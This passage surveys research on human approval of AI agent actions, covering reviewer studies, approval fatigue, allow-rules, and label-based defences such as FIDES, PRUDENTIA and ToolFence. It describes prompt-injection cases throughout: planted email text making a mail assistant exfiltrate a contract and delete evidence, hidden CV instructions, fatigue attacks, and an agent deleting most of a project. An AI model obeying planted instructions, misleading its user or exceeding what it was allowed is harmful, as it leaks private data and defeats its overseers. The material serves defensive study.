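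Tying an approval to a call covers only what the call contains. In an example from *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a user approves a command that saves changes to a software project, and the project's settings add another edited file. The command ran exactly as approved, with no attacker involved, but in 9 of 20 runs it saved a file that the approval did not cover. Wang also built an approval tied to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time, but it made no significant difference in this case because none of these had changed. Commands that can start other programs therefore still need a sandbox, even after the reviewer has approved their exact text.

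### The precedent in payment law

Banks faced a similar problem with online payments, where a criminal might persuade a customer to authenticate one payment and then use the authentication for another. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this by requiring "dynamic linking". When a customer authenticates a remote electronic payment, the bank must show the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code is tied to both, and changing either invalidates it. The bank may accept the code only once and must protect what the customer sees from alteration throughout the process.

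Kodathala and colleagues modelled their conditions for agents on this rule. The two differ mainly in how much the approval has to cover. Most of what can go wrong with a payment involves the amount or the payee, but an email can go to the right person with the wrong file attached. In their simulations, injected actions succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the reviewer saw only the payee and the amount, and 6 per cent when the reviewer saw every argument. Even a full list of arguments would not reveal that report.csv contained rows the user wanted to keep private. An approval request for a file therefore needs to show the file's history as well as the details that payment law requires.

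The regulation does not prescribe a technology, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code does not have to be calculated on the customer's own device. Agent developers must also choose where approval takes place. The design by Kodathala and colleagues uses a passkey on the user's phone to sign the digest of the action. In their experiments, this stopped no more attacks than a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. But they did not test an attacker who controlled that computer's display, and protection against such an attacker is the main reason to use a second device. The passkey also signs the digest without displaying the action, so the user still depends on the gateway's web page to show the right one.

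The European Union is preparing new payment legislation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but that Parliament had yet to hold its second reading and none of the legislation had become law.

The current regulation also lets a customer authenticate a batch of payments, with a code specific to the total amount and the listed payees. A queue of agent requests needs the same protection. If a reviewer approves forty emails together, the approval should be tied to the complete list, so that nobody can add an email or change a recipient afterwards.

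Banks may also skip this authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but only up to either a total of €100 or five consecutive payments since the customer last authenticated. Kodathala and colleagues offer a comparable option for agents, a standing approval for similar actions. It fixes the recipients and accounts, caps any amount, and limits how many times and for how long it can be used.

In their simulations, the standing approval protected an attentive reviewer against attempts to redirect later messages. But for a careless reviewer, who approved 30 per cent of requests without reading them, the standing approval raised the success rate of these attacks from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless decision also authorised later actions. A standing approval may also fix the recipient of a message but leave its text open, within a length limit. The message could then contain any private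 data the agent can read, so this kind of approval is suitable only for recipients entitled to see all of that data.

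## How reliably do people refuse harmful requests?

Real reviewers may do much worse than the careless reviewer that Kodathala and colleagues simulated. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and 910 of them approved it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

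Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. With a sample this large, chance could shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

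Anthropic reports that testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Under these conditions, people were therefore a poor backup for the classifier.

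The fall in refusals from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. But testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue did not cause most of the approvals. The fall may also partly reflect which testers were still being prompted late in a session. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If they did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

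Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6 per cent could mean that everybody catches about one such command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. If people differ that much, an organisation could respond by choosing its reviewers carefully. Otherwise, it would have to change the prompts or the workload. Anthropic seems to accept that careful reviewers exist, since its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for somebody who examines every action.

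The setting was artificial, which could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Some may have understood the command and approved it because they assumed the environment was disposable. At work they would have had more to lose, but they would also have had deadlines and nobody watching, and people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

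Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Its article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot check how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the 143 refusals came from reading the command or from occasional caution.

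Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. Willison points out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the commands through, and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests of prompt injection. An independent repeat of the tester experiment would also be useful. Until then, the 13.6 per cent figure is best read as evidence that routine prompts can fail badly, and should not be assumed to apply to every reviewer.

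### Why other reviewers refused more

Reviewers in other experiments have done much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each action of a simulated personal assistant, and they blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Reviewers given an ordinary prompt in the test of the Cumulative Consent Ledger also did better.

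| Experiment | Reviewers | What the prompt showed | Harmful requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid software testers | A command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

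None of the three experiments had real stakes, so stakes cannot explain the gap. The most obvious difference is how often harmful requests appeared. Someone who has found two harmful requests among the first six will look for a third, while someone who has approved forty harmless commands in a row has little reason to expect a harmful one. In this respect Anthropic's design is closer to ordinary work, where attacks are probably even rarer.

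The prompts were also worded differently. Yan's stated in everyday language what the assistant was asking to do, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People can see without training that a public post about being away from home could be a bad idea, but they have to work out what a shell command does before they can decide whether to refuse it.

Yan's participants also only had to supervise. The study took about 11 minutes and began by asking them which actions an assistant should take without approval, so permissions were already on their minds. Anthropic's testers had coding to finish and had to answer each prompt before they could continue.

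The two studies also counted different things as harmful. Yan's unwanted actions included buying a $12 travel insurance policy, which participants might refuse simply because they did not want it, without sensing any danger. Approval varied widely between actions, so the average share blocked depends heavily on which actions the researcher includes. Of the 34 reviewers, 88.2 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6 per cent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Without the phone call, the share of unwanted actions blocked would have been 68 per cent.

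None of the three experiments varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Designers can change only the wording and number of prompts. Organisations can't control how often attacks occur, but they could insert harmless test requests to help keep reviewers alert, much as some employers send staff fake phishing emails.

### Noticing that an agent is deceiving its user

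A hijacked agent can also mislead its user, in the reasons it gives for a request or in the work it hands over. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice. They built HAT-Lab, a platform with working copies of a mail program, a code project and other office tools, and recruited 303 people online. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with an agent that had read hidden instructions in a CV. In another, which closely resembles the inbox theft, a malicious email made the agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence.

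The introduction to the study encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent said they had noticed something or were unsure, and only 2.7 per cent could also describe the attack correctly.

Stronger warnings raised the share of people who noticed anything to 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the user when the agent produced something suspicious. Across all three groups, the share was 14.1 per cent. The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, roughly 100 people each and 183, 60 and 60, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the finding that few people noticed anything.

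The interrupting alert worked best where the user could easily check the output. In a web search task, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent, but in the mail task it rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, apparently because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

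In some tasks, technical professionals noticed a problem less often than general users did. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of general users. When it judged the quality of a candidate's code, 9.1 per cent of professionals and 13.5 per cent of general users noticed. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the content and assume that the process behind it is honest. However, so few people noticed anything that a handful of answers could account for these differences. It is safer to conclude that expertise gave no visible protection than that it did harm.

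HAT-Lab did not test approval prompts. In the mail task, the agent sent the private information without asking, so participants had no request to refuse. A prompt showing the recipient and the text might have alerted many of them. The 8.6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer would stop a theft when asked to approve it. It is more relevant to approvals based on the agent's own account of its work, since most participants accepted such an account without suspicion.

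In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in a way that did not show. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An approval prompt can fail in the same way when the reviewer reads every word but doesn't know which detail to check.

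### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Many may be clicking by reflex, but the rate alone does not prove it, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse that one and 29 others that were safe but unnecessary. An inattentive reviewer might refuse 30 safe requests, more or less at random, and approve the harmful one. Both would approve 97 per cent of requests. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how people treat safe ones. Researchers can measure attention only by including requests they know are harmful, as Anthropic did with its testers.

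Users in ordinary work reject about 3 per cent of all prompts, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused about 5 per cent of dangerous commands. The people and settings differ, but the two rates would probably be this close if tired testers barely distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones.

Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate at 93 per cent. The rate may have risen because people have become less careful, or because better models have made fewer bad proposals. The mix of prompts has also changed, since users who write permanent permissions no longer see prompts for the commands those permissions cover.

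Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, which shows that they will read a proposal and push back when they can understand it and care about the result. They reject 3 per cent of individual actions, but the two rates are not directly comparable. A plan covers a whole task and contains many choices a user might want to change, so users often reject one because they want the task done differently. A permission prompt usually concerns one small step of work the user has already requested, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject far more plans than commands.

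*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to supervise agents mainly for the quality of the work, so they may not notice a theft that leaves the work intact.

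### Approval fatigue

Security researchers studied the same weakness long before AI agents existed. Android phones used to list an application's permissions before installing it, and a 2012 study that Hossain and colleagues cite found that few users read or understood these screens attentively. A 2010 study found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Research on browser warnings was more encouraging, because it showed that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. But people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

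A phone application asks for access to a fixed resource, such as the camera, but a coding agent composes new commands as it works. This makes the reviewer's job harder because, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the user has to judge both what each command would do and whether it fits the task.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeats the purpose of a faster way of working. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 47.7 per cent.

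Most respondents (76.6 per cent) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Nearly all (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only permissions. This is a sensible way to prevent damage, but it could lead people to approve read requests that send data out in a web address.

Wu and colleagues found a similar blind spot. Among the seven types of action in their survey, developers were most likely to skip close review when approving access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is how stolen data would leave. Thirty-six per cent said they often skipped it, compared with 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

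Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents seems unlikely to have made people careless, so something else about these developers may explain the gap. But the result does not support the idea that awareness training would fix the problem.

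These surveys record what people say at one moment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's earlier and later decisions on code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Reviewers also wrote less in their comments, although the typical proposal had not become smaller. Approval of changes proposed by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern better than trust that the agents had earned, though improving agents could still explain part of the rise. Reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, so fatigue at prompts could well be stronger.

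According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. The document also mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause fatigue. A hijacked agent could make fifty harmless requests before a harmful one. Based on the figures from Anthropic's testers, that would raise the chance of approval from about 83 to 95 per cent, a small gain for the attacker only because the chance was already so high.

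### How people escape the prompts

Many users find a way to stop being asked for approval. The simplest is an allow-rule, an entry in the agent's settings that permanently permits a command. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, removes a dull prompt at little risk. A rule that permits every Python command would allow an entire data theft, because a short program in that programming language can read any file the user can read and send it anywhere.

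Rules of the second kind are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

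When approval checks are turned off, the reviewer's accuracy no longer matters, because no prompt appears. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of harmful requests when prompted, but works with the checks off a quarter of the time. The reviewer would catch only 45 per cent overall, before counting any allow-rules. A study that measures only how people answer prompts will therefore overstate the protection they get.

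Switching off the checks is less reckless when the agent runs on a disposable machine with no private data, as some people arrange. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, but Anthropic does not say how many of the unchecked sessions ran in one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Wu and colleagues note that the experienced users in Anthropic's records also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. Watching might catch a misguided change to a program, but it would not stop an email,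 which is sent before anybody can interrupt.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. A few reports involved both problems.

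One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. In another report, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of shell code and offered to stop asking about the editing command it contained, which would have approved much more than the one-word change the user had in mind.

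These reports cannot show how often user review fails, because people who lose files are more likely to post about it than people whose approval prompts worked. Most of the 290 reported incidents also had other causes, such as a mistaken model or a faulty safeguard. The reports do show a link between poor prompts and disabled prompts. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that most prompts in commercial products show one line of raw command, and that "always allow" relieves fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do.

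The alternative is to ask less often. The same survey cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands run in a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. Zhong and colleagues went further with YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent can create, edit and delete files without asking, and the user reviews all the changes before they become permanent. YoloFS interrupts the user beforehand only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a login key. On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed fewer decisions from the user with YoloFS than with the usual setup, and completed as many tasks.

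For files on the user's own computer, this is almost the reverse of a read-only default, because the agent can make changes without waiting for a decision but has to wait for one before some reads. Actions that reach outside the computer still need a decision before they run.

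## Can written rules decide instead of a person?

Written rules can replace many approval prompts, and software applies them consistently, even after many requests, when a human reviewer may be tired. But a rule can use only facts that the software can check, such as who will receive a message or where data came from. Most of the systems below therefore let rules decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. Who writes the rules also matters. In one experiment, people who wrote their own rules ended up with less protection than people who approved every action.

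### Lists of recipients, domains and amounts

The simplest rules are lists and limits. A company might let a mail assistant write to five named colleagues without asking, or let a purchasing agent pay approved suppliers up to €50, and send everything else to a reviewer. In the inbox theft, the stranger's address would not be on the list, so the contract would not go out unless a reviewer approved it. But the assistant could still send one of the five colleagues a salary file they have no right to read.

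A rule can also block too much. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. These agents read tickets, logs and chat messages, in which an attacker can plant an instruction or falsely claim that a manager has approved a change. The researchers ran 80 attacks on each of three small open models. With no defence, the models took an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of the 240 cases. A complete ban on the tool that changes network settings reduced this to 5 per cent, but also blocked all 30 changes that the organisation really had approved.

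A more specific rule avoided both problems. The software looked up each proposed change in the organisation's approval records and ran it only if the device, the change and the maintenance window all matched. It allowed all 30 approved changes and no unsafe action in the 240 attacks. The perfect score is largely a result of the design, because Shayoni and colleagues assumed attackers could not alter the records. Still, the approach suits organisations that already have a formal approval process. A person has already made the decision in another system, and the rule only checks that the agent's action matches it.

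### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designing a whole agent instead of judging single calls. It concerns three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with outsiders.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, Meta says the agent needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

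The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property includes changes as well as outward communication, so it also covers an agent that deletes files. To bring a mail assistant within the limit, the developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real mail. The remaining option is an approval gate with an allowlist, which lets the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

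An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent might search the web while it has no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. That loss must be permanent, because any planted text from the web is still in the agent's context.

The rule is easy to remember, but applying it takes judgement. Cline's maintainers might have concluded that their agent had no access to sensitive systems, although the cache it shared with the release job gave it some. The rule is also coarse, because once an assistant with private data has opened a single newsletter, every message it sends needs supervision, even a reply confirming lunch. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning and that approval works poorly for background tasks.

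### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control allows finer rules because it tracks each piece of data instead of the whole session. Software attaches labels to the data an agent reads, carries them over to anything the agent derives from it, and checks them before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a system of this kind, FIDES, at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it.

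Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol (A, B and C) may read document *x*, while Bob, Carol and Dan (B, C and D) may read document *y*. An agent combines the two into a summary, *z*. Alice must not see the summary because it may reveal something from *y*, and Dan must not see it because it may reveal something from *x*. Only people who may read both documents may read the result:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*) = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

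Integrity works in a similar way, so the summary is untrusted if either document is. A language model can draw on anything in its context, and the software cannot reliably tell which parts influenced an answer. By default, the software therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything the model has read.

FIDES checks these labels against two basic policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, calls them trusted action and permitted flow.

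- Trusted action: the agent may do something consequential only if the model made that decision in a context free of untrusted data.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it, so that recipients ⊆ readers(data).

### The inbox theft under both policies

In the inbox theft, the stranger's message is labelled untrusted, so opening it makes the assistant's context untrusted. The trusted action check then stops the assistant from sending anything. The permitted flow check also blocks the theft, because the contract's label lists the user and perhaps the supplier, but not the stranger. Neither check requires the software to recognise the planted text as an attack.

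Each policy alone leaves a gap. Under permitted flow, a hijacked assistant could not send the contract to the stranger, but it could tell a colleague to ignore a security alert. Under trusted action, an assistant that had read nothing untrusted could send the contract to anyone. The user would normally have asked for this, but it could also be the model's mistake. Costa and colleagues get the strongest guarantee by requiring both policies.

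The obvious way to apply the trusted action rule would make a mail assistant nearly useless. Almost every inbox contains messages from strangers, so an assistant that had read the inbox could not send the user's manager a summary of it. FIDES solves this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

1. The planning model asks for the emails. The software stores their text in a variable, which is a named container, and shows the model only the name.
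2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. The software stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the send function with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable. The software inserts the summary just before it sends the message.

The planning model chose the action and the recipient without reading any email, so the call satisfies trusted action. Planted text can still make the summary false or empty, but it cannot change who receives the summary.

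Sometimes the planning model must learn something from the emails before it can continue, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an attacker's instruction, so a designer can reasonably let the planning model see it. The attacker can still influence which answer the planning model receives.

The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls or in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent had read something private.

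### What the labels and tools have to get right

These policies depend on accurate labels. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the test suite used it. A company cannot do this, because it does not know where attackers will plant their text. It would have to base its labels on facts it already holds, such as an email's verified sender or a file's sharing settings, which are often wrong. If somebody has mistakenly shared a confidential folder with the whole company, permitted flow will let the agent send its contents to any employee.

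The tools must also behave as their descriptions say. *APPA* (2026), a system that can also work with tools nobody has fully labelled, lists what its guarantees depend on, including the engine that checks the rules, the stated effects of each tool, and the programs that clean or convert data. If a person or model has classified a tool that can send data out as harmless, as sometimes happens, neither policy will apply to it.

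Some designs need more detailed tool descriptions than developers normally write. In CaMeL, another system that separates planning from untrusted data, the planning model writes a program before any tool returns a result, so the format of each result must be specified in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two test suites did not state these formats, so the researchers had to add them. They consider this a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools.

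Labels also tend to become stricter as a session continues. If Bob's assistant reads ten documents, the list of people who may see its next answer can shrink to Bob alone, even if the answer uses only one of those documents. *Sightline* (2026) calls these unnecessary restrictions "label creep" and tests ways to estimate which inputs contributed to a result. Its best method removed the most label creep, and no attack got past the trust check, but the method lost the labels for a small share of the attack-related data. A system that uses such estimates therefore blocks less legitimate work but gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

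An older remedy is to allow controlled exceptions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds. Declassification releases specified private information, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A person can make either decision, so a system built to replace human reviewers may still need them.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

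Early systems stopped attacks but left many ordinary tasks undone. In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the test environment that CapLite's developers also used. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks, along with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none did once FIDES enforced the policies. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack.

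| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design. A typical task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make it do. The policy cannot distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from a bill an attacker has planted, because both are instructions in untrusted text. Other failures happened because the model had difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

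Sources disagree about how much CaMeL hinders ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran it with the model Qwen3-max and found that it completed 43.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3 per cent for an undefended agent, and took about 13 times as long. They were comparing it with their own system, and CaMeL depends heavily on how well the model writes programs, so neither paper establishes how much it would hinder ordinary tasks with a current model.

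### Counting the approvals that remain

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are biased against rules. The researchers who made them counted a task as failed when a policy blocked an action, but let the undefended agent do anything. In practice, an agent without such policies usually has to ask a person before each consequential action. A fairer comparison would count how many approvals each agent needs to finish the same work.

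They propose two measures. Let *v* be the number of actions in a task that the policies cannot clear and that a person must therefore approve. Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of *v* over all the tasks that the agent completes. The task completion rate at *k*, written TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks that it completes with no more than *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks)

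Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need zero, one and four approvals, and fails the last. Its load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 25 per cent, TCR@1 is 50 per cent and TCR@4 is 75 per cent.

The researchers then extended FIDES into PRUDENTIA to try to keep the load low. In FIDES, the planning model is not given the policies and may open a variable unnecessarily, which makes its context untrusted and blocks later actions. In PRUDENTIA, the model is told which policy covers each tool, and it must explain why it needs to see untrusted text and what it will do afterwards. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

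| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Same agent, with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while the agent that always asked needed about three for every four. The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5 against 50.3 per cent) and had three times the approval load. It also cost between four and six US cents per task, compared with about one cent or less for an agent with labels and policies but no hidden text.

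The researchers also used WASP, a test in which an agent operates copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the only legitimate tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, and the agent could do both without reading what other users had written. WASP therefore measures how well hiding text works when the agent does not need to read it.

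Human-in-the-loop load counts how often a person is interrupted, but doesn't measure how well they respond. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer approves every legitimate action and stops every attack, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The remaining prompts are also riskier than the ones the policies removed, because they appear when untrusted text may have influenced the agent, which is when an attack is most likely. A reviewer who sees seven prompts instead of 52 has more time for each, but approving one without checking it is more likely to let an attack through.

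### Endorsing one email instead of ten actions

PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user about data instead of actions. Suppose a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. Email is untrusted, so an agent that read the list in the ordinary way would need ten approvals. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the email. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted and the agent carries out all ten tasks without asking again.

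The user then has to judge a text instead of an action. Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item telling the agent to send the latest contract to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user would see a request that named the contract and the address. Under endorsement, the user has to notice one line in an email, possibly in white type or below a long signature, and work out what the agent will do with it, because the agent won't ask again before sending the contract.

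Endorsement also weakens the check on recipients. In PRUDENTIA, a tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of two conditions, trusted action or permitted flow. Once the user has endorsed the email, the context counts as trusted, so the agent may send the contract to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues left out a general option to declassify private data because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. But a mistaken endorsement can have much the same effect for outgoing messages.

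A designer could avoid most of the prompts at less risk by still requiring permitted flow after an endorsement. The ten tasks would then run without further prompts unless one of them sent data to someone not entitled to it. The software could also show the user the ten items it had extracted and endorse only those, so that hidden text elsewhere in the email stayed untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompt to future work, but suggest that it show the labels and where the data came from.

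### Tying each argument to the user's request

ToolFence, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from the user's request instead of labels on all the data. It mainly targets attacks that use the right tool with the wrong details. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, a rule that permits the payment tool will also permit a payment to an attacker.

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, where its sensitive arguments must come from, and how often the agent may use it. If the user asks to pay BillPay $100, the permission covers one $100 payment to BillPay. Ordinary software checks every call against the list. If a planted message changes the recipient to Mallory, the software refuses the payment, because text from a tool cannot create a permission, though it can supply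 evidence. If a legitimate step is missing from the list, another model can add a permission for it.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 per cent to zero. The protected agent completed 64.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, two percentage points fewer than an undefended agent, and took 1.63 times as long. In a separate test with Llama 3.3, Li and colleagues removed the checks on arguments but kept those on tools. The attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24 per cent, so a list of permitted tools would miss many of the attacks that ToolFence stops.

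ToolFence was much less effective against attacks that unfold over many steps. It was tested on AgentLAB, a test suite in which attackers spread their instructions over several records. With Qwen3-max, 29.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, down from 76.3 per cent without a defence. Some attacks made a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions then granted a permission that was too broad.

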